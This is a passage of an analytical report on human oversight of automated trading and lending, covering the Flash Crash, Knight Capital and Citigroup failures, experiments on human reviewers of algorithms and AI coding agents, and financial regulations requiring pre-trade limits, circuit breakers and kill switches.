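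A lender has plenty of time to respond, but may get no alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lender's software approves 10,000 loans a month and expects 2% of them to fail. The economy worsens and the true figure rises to 4%, but each approval still looks normal at the time, and the first defaults appear only after nine months. By then, the lender has made 1,800 more bad loans than it expected.

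This makes handover easier once someone knows it is needed, because a committee can spend a week deciding what to change. Recognizing the need is harder. An officer who reads applications one at a time will struggle to spot the problem, especially if she sees only the middling scores and the new defaults are among borrowers who scored in the 820s. A colleague who tracks how many recent borrowers miss their first payments has a better chance.

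### When many firms stop together

A driver who takes over usually finds the surrounding traffic behaving normally, but a trader who takes over may find the whole market behaving abnormally. Stein warned that many firms pursue the same strategy in similar ways, and Allen fears that reliance on a few algorithms will produce what she calls "correlation by algorithm". If 40 funds' programs sell in response to the same signal, the price falls, which may trigger more selling. The trader who takes over at one fund then has to work out whether the price reflects bad news about the company or only selling by the other 39 programs. This makes handover harder, because the automated selling she has to respond to also distorts the price she needs to interpret it.

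There may also be very few people to take over. *Helping investors keep their footing in shifting sands* (Stein, 2017) mentions a report that one major investment bank had cut its equity traders from 600 to two. Two people may manage the exceptions on an ordinary day, but not if most of the bank's programs raise alerts in the same minute.

Markets have one advantage over roads, because an exchange can stop everyone trading on it at once. Baxter and Cartlidge would allow a machine to shut down a single faulty system, but they want traders, regulators and exchanges to take part in any decision to close a whole market. Air traffic controllers are independent of the airlines, whereas the people overseeing trades are traders themselves, with an interest in exploiting any anomaly they see. Exchanges also have to coordinate their halts, or business will move to one that is still open.

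A stopped car can be a hazard, but it normally does less harm than one that keeps driving when it can't detect what's around it. When even one trading firm stops, it reduces liquidity, the ability of others to buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Suppose five firms each stand ready to buy 10,000 shares near the current price. If four withdraw, an investor who must sell 30,000 shares can sell only 10,000 near that price and has to accept much less for the rest.

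Baxter and Cartlidge summarise a British government study which found that computer-based trading had generally improved liquidity and cut investors' costs. But in uncertain periods, high-frequency firms tend to leave the market just when others most need someone to trade with. Leaving is a sensible minimal risk manoeuvre for each firm, but together the firms make the market more dangerous.

A lender faces a similar choice. If it suspends automatic approvals in a recession, it avoids some bad loans but also turns away or delays people who would have repaid.

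Handover is harder in finance because there is no obviously safe state to fall back on when nobody responds. Halting the whole market comes closer to being safe, since it gives people time to think and nobody has to sell when there are few buyers. But it also prevents investors who need their money from selling, and prices in other markets may keep moving.

### Who bears the loss

Allen stresses that a financial crisis hurts bystanders through unemployment, poverty and illness. Bystanders are at risk on the road too, as the Tempe crash showed, but a driver is usually in danger herself, so she has a strong reason to take over. A trader may lose her bonus or her job, and her firm can lose no more than it has. These limited losses don't slow the trader's response, but they give the firm less reason to pay for good supervision than society would want, and so make a successful handover less likely.

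Financial harm is easier to undo, however. Exchanges can cancel trades, and a lender can give a borrower more time to pay. Allen suggests that people who maintain the records of digital tokens should be able to reverse mistaken transactions. Such powers reduce the harm from a missed handover but don't eliminate it. Baxter and Cartlidge point out that any cut-off for cancelling trades produces arbitrary winners and losers, and that investors may stay away if they can't be sure a completed trade will stand.

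### Which human, and for what?

Buckley and colleagues want to keep humans in the loop by making people inside a firm personally responsible for its AI, rather than by having a trader ready to shut it off. They propose this because they doubt that regulators can supervise the AI effectively from outside. The firm would have to investigate a system before using it, be able to explain its results, and set up a committee to review it. Nobody could escape liability by arguing that the software was a black box.

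Holding a senior manager responsible largely avoids relying on anyone's vigilance, because the manager can decide months in advance what limits a program has, how many people supervise it and whether the firm should use it at all. It is also fairer to blame an executive who can change the software than someone who can't. The risk is that the firm names someone without those powers, who then becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, as Uber's test driver arguably did.

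Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn in *Humans in the Loop* that policymakers who worry that an algorithm can't do something often add a person to the process and assume that she will make up for it. The three law professors call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers who fall into it expect the combination to have the strengths of both, but combining people and machines also creates new problems, such as complacency. More than 40 American government policies require some human involvement in algorithmic decisions.

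Crootof and colleagues ask regulators to say what the person is there to do, without taking a side on whether people or machines should decide. The roles they list include correcting errors, keeping a system resilient, bearing responsibility and slowing a process down. Each role has different requirements. A trader who is supposed to correct errors needs independent information and enough time to use it. If her purpose is to slow trading down, a compulsory delay might be enough without her. If she is there to bear responsibility, she needs authority over the program. A rule that only requires "human oversight" doesn't specify which role she has or what she needs to perform it.

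The two proposals can support each other, because a personally liable manager has a reason to design the trader's job properly. But liability could also tempt her to add a reviewer who looks reassuring on paper and costs little. Crootof and colleagues would therefore regulate the person and the machine as one system, and they cite American rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successful examples.

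### How much precaution?

Allen uses "precaution" to mean avoiding serious harm even when nobody can say how likely it is. She wants regulators to consider approving algorithms before firms use them, and to require that their designers allow for rare disasters. She also suggests a built-in circuit breaker for assets that carry out transactions automatically. She doesn't ask firms to prove that an algorithm is safe, which she thinks is probably impossible.

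Allen concedes that many of the businesses she discusses were still small, and that none had been through a crisis. In 2017 the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, saw no compelling risk to stability from new financial technology. She answers that such firms can very quickly grow from insignificant to too big to fail, and that rules written after a crisis can do little to contain it.

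A review of Allen's later book, also called *Driverless Finance*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects this approach. The reviewer complains that Allen keeps describing what "can" or "might" happen without estimating the probability, and that she uses the image of the driverless car to frighten policymakers. Governments have been trying to prevent crises since the Panic of 1907, and the reviewer sees little reason to trust them with the next one. The reviewer also argues that if a payment company tells customers clearly that the government doesn't insure their balances, those who leave money there have chosen the risk.

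The complaint about probabilities is fair. Without any estimate of how likely harm is, a presumption in favour of precaution could block almost any product, including lending software that makes fewer mistakes than loan officers. The point about choice is weaker, because it applies to the company's customers but not to someone who loses her job when a crisis spreads.

Cars are also a less convincing model of precaution than Allen suggests when she contrasts finance with the extensive testing of autonomous vehicles before sale. American carmakers can sell hands-free Level 2 systems without prior approval. Approving algorithms in advance could repeat the gap between vehicle approval and driver licensing. A regulator might establish that a trading program keeps to its limits without knowing whether the two people left on the desk could take over from it.

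## Evidence from trading failures and tests of human reviewers

Two kinds of evidence can test these comparisons. Official investigators have reconstructed several trading failures almost minute by minute, including what warnings people received and what they did next. Researchers have also run experiments on people who check an algorithm's decisions, including some about loans. The trading failures took people by surprise with real money at stake, but each happened only once, while the experiments allow comparisons but usually involved participants who knew that checking was their task.

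### The Flash Crash: machines stop and people decide

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). (The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, regulates American futures markets.)

At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began to sell about $4.1 billion of E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Financial Planning, a trade magazine, names the firm as Waddell & Reed and reports that its trader picked the execution algorithm from a pull-down menu. The algorithm targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands, the target would be 900, and if a panic raised volume to 50,000, the target would rise to 4,500, however far the price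 had fallen.

By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors reducing their holdings had sold about 80,000 in all, while those adding to theirs had bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute any. Selling pressure then eased and the price began to recover. The fund manager's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

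The five-second pause was too short for anyone to find out why the market was falling. Drivers in the simulators usually had longer than that to steer round one crashed car. The pause may have helped by giving buyers' orders, many of them from other programs, time to accumulate. If so, it worked automatically, without human judgement.

The handover to people came in the market for individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved beyond preset limits. The CFTC and SEC explain that these pauses were meant to let traders and risk managers assess the market before trading resumed. Some firms then offered worse prices or fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but they could trade the shares of only some of the companies they usually handled because volume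 had risen almost tenfold.

Some shares had very few buyers left. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from their value moments before, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Most of the market was much calmer, and over 98% of the roughly two billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price. The worst was over by about 3:00.

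This resembles a requested handover on the road, because the firms' systems detected conditions outside their limits, stopped by themselves and left the decision to people. Unlike in the Level 3 sequence, the systems stopped before anyone had to respond.

The traders' main difficulty seems to have been judgment rather than inattention. They knew that something was badly wrong, but they had to decide whether the prices were genuine, whether their data could be trusted and whether the exchanges would let their trades stand. A louder alarm would not have helped them decide. They also had no deadline for resuming. A trader could protect her own firm by staying out, although the market became less stable as more traders did so. Capacity limited the return to manual trading, since even a well-practised trader can't do by hand what a program had been doing across hundreds of shares, with ten times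 the usual volume.

### Knight Capital: 97 emails and 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a fault in one of its systems cost it more than $460 million in one morning. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

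The faulty system was a router, which divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. While Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers in late July, a technician missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The missed server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, and they never retested the function.

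The new code reused the software switch that had once activated Power Peg. When orders with that switch turned on reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg, which had no working way to stop. If a customer wanted 100 shares, the program could buy 100, then another 100, and keep buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but Knight had not designed it to pass that information to the router.

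From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees emails that referred to the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". They received 97 of these warnings before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them or used them to diagnose the fault later that morning.

Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read such messages as they arrived. Unlike drivers who have been told what a takeover chime means, the recipients had no instruction to treat the emails as warnings, so complacency is a poor explanation for their inaction. The SEC concluded that a procedure for including these messages in the firm's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

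When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that temporarily held trades the system could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit for this account, but exceeding it did not stop the router. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, so staff had to know the figure already. The screen also generated no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because trades from several sources ended up in the same account, staff couldn't quickly tell which system was responsible.

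Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse because the old code was still on those servers, so orders reaching them started Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. The eventual loss averaged about $170,000 per second of trading. At that rate, stopping ten minutes earlier would have saved roughly $100 million, although the actual saving would have depended on prices when Knight closed out its positions.

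People at Knight therefore saw the trouble early but couldn't interpret it. Drivers in the Leeds simulator began steering soon after the automation switched off, but their steering stayed poor for much longer. Knight's staff also acted before they understood the situation, but the wrong action at a computer can multiply the error rather than just fail to correct it. Disconnecting the router first and looking for the cause afterwards would have been safer. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

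Knight had suffered a smaller failure ten months earlier, in October 2011. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It made changes to prevent that particular mistake but did not examine more generally how to stop a system that was sending erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges over the 2012 failure.

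### Citigroup: 711 warnings in one box

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but accidentally created an order worth $444 billion. Two regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises firms' financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account.

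The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their total value. Each unit was worth about $7,700. The display of the order's value was missing its price feed, so the software used a default price of minus one. The display showed minus 58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure for a sale of $58 million. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct, much larger total, but the trader checked only this one.

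| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that normally monitors the bank's own automated orders hands its duties to another desk because of planned leave |
| 08:54 | The trader starts entering the order |
| 08:56 | A pop-up appears with 711 warnings, and the trader overrides those that can be overridden |
| 08:56:40 | Automated selling begins |
| 08:56:46 | The covering desk has by now received 284 alerts about very large orders |
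| 09:07 | The trader looks at a separate risk screen and sees that something is wrong |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A third team emails the covering desk about the incident |

According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the 711 warnings in the pop-up were "hard blocks", which a trader could not override. The rest were overridable "soft blocks". Only 18 lines were visible at a time, and the software let the trader choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling down. Reading the whole list at two seconds a line would have taken almost 24 minutes.

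One soft warning should have made the trader stop, because it concerned the value of the whole order. But without the price feed the system could not calculate that value, so the message showed only that market data was missing. A final confirmation box did show the total, about $196 billion after the hard blocks had removed some of the shares, but the trader clicked "OK".

The bad list therefore doesn't fully explain the failure. The last box correctly showed an amount more than 3,000 times the intended sum, but the trader had already seen a figure that appeared to confirm the order and dismissed one set of warnings. A user who routinely dismisses pop-ups with one click may come to treat that click as part of placing an order. The PRA observed that traders could easily click through the warnings, which limited their value as a control. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue"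 for a similar habit among people who supervise AI agents.

The algorithm that carried out the order worked as designed. It split the sale into small pieces to be sold over the day, and other controls suspended 242 of the 284 share orders it had begun. This is largely why Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. Even so, within five minutes of the start, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4% below its previous close. The bank lost $48 million and paid the two regulators about £62 million in fines.

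The people assigned to monitor the trading did not find the error. Staff on the covering desk, whose main job was to look after external clients' orders, did not pass on the 284 alerts. As the market fell, they phoned other desks and checked newswires to find out why, although the evidence was in their own monitoring system. The third team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, and the remaining eight gave little idea of the scale of the problem. The team's email arrived 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and the team followed up four hours later.

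The trader found the mistake on the risk screen, which contradicted what the trader believed about the order in a way that hundreds of warnings had not. The screen should have shown an exposure of about $1.1 billion, with the bank standing to gain if shares rose. Instead, it showed an exposure of $800 million in the opposite direction, growing quickly. Cancelling the order took about another three and a half minutes.

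Citigroup had received earlier signs that its alerts were hard to use. In May 2018, a client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that the two trades would cancel out. An exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase and resent part of it, but did not see the rejected sale until the market had closed. The bank bought two million shares without selling any, pushed up the price and lost $2.7 million when the price fell back. The PRA found that the monitoring system neither ranked alerts by size or urgency nor showed when two orders belonged together, so staff worked through the alerts in sequence.

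A simple automatic limit would have prevented the 2022 incident. Its absence was a more ordinary weakness than a distracted trader, and cheaper to fix. The FCA found that Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of an order since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, while the London desk had none. Another control, which suspended trading in a share after a large price move, had been loosened from 5% to 15% at the start of the Covid pandemic, and nobody had reviewed it since.

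### Which failures were handovers?

| Failure | Warning people received | Time available | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Firms' own systems paused | No deadline to resume, though the worst of the crisis in shares lasted about 15 minutes | Handover from machine to person |
| Knight Capital | 97 emails not designed as alerts | About 89 minutes before the market opened, then 45 minutes of growing losses | Silent failure, followed by a forced handover |
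| Citigroup | A pop-up with 711 warnings, then 284 alerts to another desk | Unlimited before the trader clicked, then about 14 minutes of selling | Human input error and failed controls |

Only the Flash Crash involved a clear request for people to take over from automation. At Knight, staff had to take over once the router went wrong, but no system had alerted them that it could not continue. At Citigroup, the original mistake was human, and the machine carried it out. The trader's approval was supposed to catch errors, and the trader did eventually stop an automated process, but it would be misleading to call this a handover, because the machine could still perform its task.

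People in all three cases had much more time than drivers usually do. Knight's first email arrived about 88 minutes before the market opened, while the Delft drivers had seven seconds. Citigroup's pop-up would have stayed open as long as the trader needed. Even after the erroneous selling started, the trader had minutes to limit the damage.

These figures don't all measure the same thing. A time budget ends when harm occurs, and at Knight and Citigroup harm began almost as soon as the erroneous trading did. Knight's staff had 89 minutes before 9:30, and almost no time afterwards, to prevent any loss at all. They had the 45 minutes after 9:30 to limit the loss.

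More time therefore did not guarantee a better response. At Knight, the useful warning wasn't labelled as one, and at Citigroup it was buried in a list or sent to people whose main work was something else. Another hour with the emails would probably have achieved nothing at Knight. Average takeover times from cars are of little use here because they are measured from a recognised alarm, and the difficulty at both firms was recognising the warning.

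Like crash reports, these investigations omit the warnings that worked, so they can't establish how often human supervision breaks down.

### Tests of people who check decisions

In experiments on lending, a person sees an application, receives an algorithm's recommendation or score, and decides whether to follow it. Researchers record correct decisions as well as mistakes, so they can calculate an error rate. The decisions are less urgent than those made during a trading failure.

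The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. About 1,400 people working in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some used an AI designed to be fair, while others used one that discriminated by gender. The professionals were about as likely to follow the discriminatory recommendations as the fair ones, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews and workshops afterwards, participants indicated that they often put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

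The participants had relevant jobs, and the sample was large. But discrimination is hard to detect one application at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software approves 70% of men and 60% of equally qualified women. Each woman's rejection may look reasonable, since the software also rejects 30% of the men. A reviewer who sees ten applications has almost no chance of detecting the pattern, while an analyst who compares several thousand could find it easily. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to remove bias, but weaker evidence about whether they can spot an obviously absurd recommendation.

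For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited members of the public through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one version of the experiment, participants estimated whether a criminal defendant would fail to return to court or be arrested again if released before trial, and in the other, whether a borrower would fail to repay a loan. The researchers compared several ways of presenting an algorithm's risk score, such as with an explanation or with feedback on earlier answers.

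Having the score generally improved people's predictions, but no way of presenting it made them reliable supervisors. Participants couldn't accurately judge their own performance or the algorithm's, and they didn't adjust how much they relied on the algorithm according to how well it performed. They also responded to the scores in biased ways. These participants had no professional training and little at stake, so a bank's loan officers might do better. But participants failed in both subject areas and under every presentation, so a badly designed screen is an unlikely explanation.

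A field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), *Machine + man*, points in the other direction. Among lenders using an AI-based model to assess credit, it gave a randomly chosen group a slider to adjust the model's assessments. These lenders achieved better results than those without the slider. Because the assignment was random and the lending was real, this is good evidence that human judgement can improve on an algorithm in at least one setting.

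### When an override helps

The results are compatible if what matters is which decisions people change. Suppose that a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right. A reviewer overrides 50. If the model was wrong in 30 of those cases and right in 20, she corrects 30 errors and introduces 20, and accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. If the figures are reversed, it falls to 89%. In general, for a reviewer who overrides k decisions out of N and is right in a share q of those overrides:

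change in accuracy = k(2q − 1)/N

The reviewer helps only if q is more than one half. (This treats both kinds of error as equally serious. For a lender, a bad loan may cost more than a good customer turned away, so the required share could be higher or lower.)

A reviewer who overrode the model at random would be right only 10% of the time, because the model is wrong in only 10% of cases. To be right half the time, she has to pick out cases where an error is at least five times as likely as usual. If the model improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, she has to find cases where an error is at least 50 times as likely as usual. Improving the model therefore makes it harder for the reviewer to add anything, even if her attention and skill stay the same.

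A reviewer can improve on a model's decision if she knows something the model doesn't. A lender may have heard that a customer has just lost its largest contract, or may remember an earlier dispute. This could be why discretion helped in the field experiment, although the lenders' experience or financial interest could also explain it. Green and Chen's participants had no history with the defendants and borrowers they judged. To improve on the algorithm, they mostly had to weigh the same sort of information differently, and statistical software is usually better at weighing such information.

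The lenders could also choose when and how far to adjust the model, while a compulsory reviewer must judge every case she receives. Someone who acts only when she has a good reason may have a high q even if her general judgement is no better than the model's. This suggests giving reviewers new information and letting them concentrate on cases where it matters, but it doesn't show that the same person could spot a fault among thousands of normal decisions. The experiments differ in participants, tasks, incentives and measures of success, so comparing them can't show which of these explains the different results.

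The lenders in Costello, Down and Mehta's study also routinely adjusted a working system rather than taking over from one that had stopped working, which kept them involved and in practice. Their success supports keeping people active in lending decisions but offers little evidence about calling them in after a long absence.

### Confidence and silent defects

Another experiment, from outside finance, comes closer to the problem of a fault without an alarm. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people who supervised an AI agent that wrote computer code. The participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least basic Python.

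Each participant completed six short tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a visible defect, which caused an automatic check to fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, the defect was silent, and the code passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions, so a pass did not prove the code correct. Participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent before handing in the work.

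Participants corrected 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. Success varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Their confidence hardly varied, averaging about 4.1 on a scale from one to five in both rounds of the experiment. They had rated their confidence at four or five in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether the code was all right.

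In 65 of the 71 cases, the participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one before accepting the code, but many of these checks could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would, since the balance should come to zero.

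Dissanayake and colleagues examined where participants' checks failed. In 40 cases, participants tested something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence of the defect. They recognised what it meant in 30 cases and fixed the code in 26. They corrected two more defects by other routes. In the remaining five of the 35 cases, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen, as the Citigroup trader did with the final confirmation box.

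More skilled programmers corrected more of the silent defects. Beginners corrected about 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the exact percentages are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of using AI agents did not seem to help. If that holds more widely, it counts against the idea that people will learn to supervise automation just by using it a lot, and in favour of making sure they can do the task themselves.

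People who found a defect spent almost twice as long on the task as those who missed it, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Participants wore glasses that recorded their eye movements and a watch that recorded their heart rate and breathing, but neither device's data reliably predicted whether they would find the defect. It may therefore be hard to monitor a trader the way a car monitors its driver. Software that rewarded clicks and keystrokes might even give less careful people higher scores.

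A visible defect may have made participants more careful, but a single task with correct code may have been enough to restore most of their trust. Participants corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 results came from just six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. Across all the tasks, participants were no better at finding silent defects after they had seen a visible one than before.

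Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They saw the results of their first three tasks before the second round began, so both feedback and practice may have helped. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but targeted them better and interpreted the results more accurately. Their confidence did not change significantly.

The setting limits what a bank can learn from this. The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the faults, and participants had little to lose. Several said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered. Unlike a coder, a trader may also lose more money while she stops to think. The basic difficulty probably carries over, because a trader too may run a check, see nothing wrong and not realise that the check could never have detected the fault.

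### What a trading experiment would have to measure

None of these experiments measures how well a person takes over a live trading system after it has run reliably for months. The loan reviewers made one decision after another and didn't have to bring a running process under control. The coders met a defect in two of every three tasks. In Cartlidge and Cliff's laboratory markets, people traded alongside programs, and nobody was responsible for taking over from a faulty one. The three trading failures are closer to real conditions, but without a comparison group they can't show whether a long quiet period made anyone slower to respond.

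A direct test could have traders supervise a program in a realistic simulated market that ran without trouble for different lengths of time before the same fault appeared. Researchers would record when each trader first looked at the relevant information, recognised the fault and stopped the program. They would also have to record what happened next, because a trader who stops a program within a minute may still handle the unwanted shares badly. Some faults should trigger an alarm and others should not, since the Knight and Citigroup cases suggest that faults without an alarm are harder to deal with.

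Such a test would be expensive. If 50 traders each worked for six months before their first fault, researchers would need 25 years of working time to collect 50 observations. Giving each trader ten faults wouldn't save money, because after the first, she would know that more might come. A bank could collect some of this evidence more cheaply by planting occasional faults in a copy of its trading system during ordinary shifts, without telling the traders which shifts. The traders would have to supervise the copy as part of their normal work, or they would soon learn that faults on that screen were drills.

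## How financial regulators provide for human intervention

Staff at Knight Capital and Citigroup had warnings and time to act, but still acted late. Regulators can respond to such failures by requiring automatic controls that stop bad orders before anyone notices them, or by putting a named person in charge and requiring them to do the job properly. Financial rules do both, but are much more precise about the automatic controls.

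### Limits that need nobody's attention

In the United States, the SEC adopted its Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that trade on an exchange themselves or let customers trade through their connection. Before an order goes out, the broker's system must check it and reject it if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The system must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to a customer, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

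People do their part earlier, when they set the limits. If they set one too high, it won't stop the order. The rule was already in force when Knight's router malfunctioned in 2012, but the limit on the account that accumulated the unwanted shares wasn't connected to any control that could stop trading.

Exchanges have a second safeguard, called circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

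Individual shares have their own limits. For most large companies, trades can't take place more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price is stuck at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

A circuit breaker stops trading in the same way whether the cause is a faulty program, a mistyped order or a war, and trading resumes afterwards without anyone having to identify the cause. People can use the 15-minute halt to think, but the safeguard still works if they don't.

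### The standards for trading algorithms

The EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, usually called RTS 6, cover an algorithm from its first test to its emergency shutdown. Britain kept the rules when it left the EU, and the text appears in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

| Step | Who must act | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a new or substantially changed algorithm | A person chosen by senior management | Before use |
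| Block an order outside set limits | The firm's system | Before the order enters the market |
| Disable a strategy that has repeated too often | The system, and a designated employee to restart it | After a preset number of repetitions |
| Raise an alert about unexpected trading | The system | Within five seconds |
| Respond to the alert | The trader in charge and independent risk staff | "As soon as possible" |
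| Cancel outstanding orders | The firm, under its own policy | Immediately, once someone decides to |

A firm has to test an algorithm away from its live systems and show that it works in stressed markets. It must set limits in advance on what the algorithm may trade, how much, and on how many exchanges. Someone chosen by senior management must review any important change to the live system before it is made, and the firm must record who made the change and who approved it.

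Once a year, the firm tests whether its systems and controls can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. The test is weak if those months were quiet. During the Flash Crash, some firms faced almost ten times their usual volume.

While the algorithm is trading, the system must block orders whose price, value or size is out of bounds, and must cap the number of messages it sends. The firm can send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department verifies it and a designated individual authorises it. At Citigroup, by contrast, a trader could override a long list of soft warnings with one click.

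The repetition limit, or "throttle", is probably the regulation's best answer to the handover problem. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system switches it off until a designated employee switches it on again. If the employee is not paying attention, the firm misses some trades, whereas with an ordinary alarm the fault would continue. A suitable throttle might have stopped Knight's router from buying the same 100 shares over and over.

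The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must risk staff who don't report to that trader and can challenge her. The regulator and the exchanges must be able to reach the people monitoring at any time, and the firm must test its contact procedures, including the out-of-hours ones. The independence is sensible because two people sharing a monitoring task readily relax when they know the other is there, but it doesn't remove the danger, since both may be looking at the same misleading screen.

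The five-second limit applies only to the machine, and the regulation sets no deadline for the slower human response. Such a deadline would be hard to write, because some alerts need ten seconds' thought and others an hour's. At the average rate of Knight's losses, five seconds alone cost about $850,000. Exchanges face the same limit for their own monitoring alerts under a companion regulation on EUR-Lex, which describes five seconds as the longest delay compatible with being effective.

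Finally, the firm must have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange. It has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, so that it can cancel only the faulty ones. The firm also needs a plan for managing shares it has already bought or sold. It must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and must review and test these arrangements every year.

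### What supervisors found in 2025

In its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA looked at how ten firms that trade with their own money were complying. It found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls and that, at many of them, an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm's own servers.

The weaknesses were mostly on the human side. Some firms had not clearly decided or written down who was responsible for the controls, and some lists of algorithms didn't show who was allowed to operate them. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, and some firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers had a poor understanding of how the suppliers had developed them. Testing at some firms was unsophisticated or covered too few kinds of market. Sometimes a few people had to deal with a large volume of alerts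 about possible market abuse.

The FCA thought firms had improved overall since a similar review in 2018. It asked some of them for attestations, formal statements that a firm has done what the regulator wanted. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, gives the number as two.

The review is reassuring about the automatic limits at the ten firms sampled, but much less informative about human intervention. The FCA read the firms' self-assessments, asked for data and held meetings. Its published findings don't include how long traders took to respond to alerts, or whether anyone had ever used the kill switch outside a test.

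### Naming someone to blame in advance

Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes a named individual answerable for each important part of a financial firm. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other firms since 2019. A senior manager needs the regulator's approval, and a written statement sets out what she is responsible for. When the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can act against her personally if it shows that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

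Buckley and colleagues favour this kind of personal responsibility, and it falls on someone who can change the system well before anything goes wrong. But she can't tell from "reasonable steps" how many programs one person can supervise, and she may find out only when an investigator disagrees with her.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard that output, and stop the system with a button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. The article also names automation bias as something the overseer should "remain aware" of. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the task.

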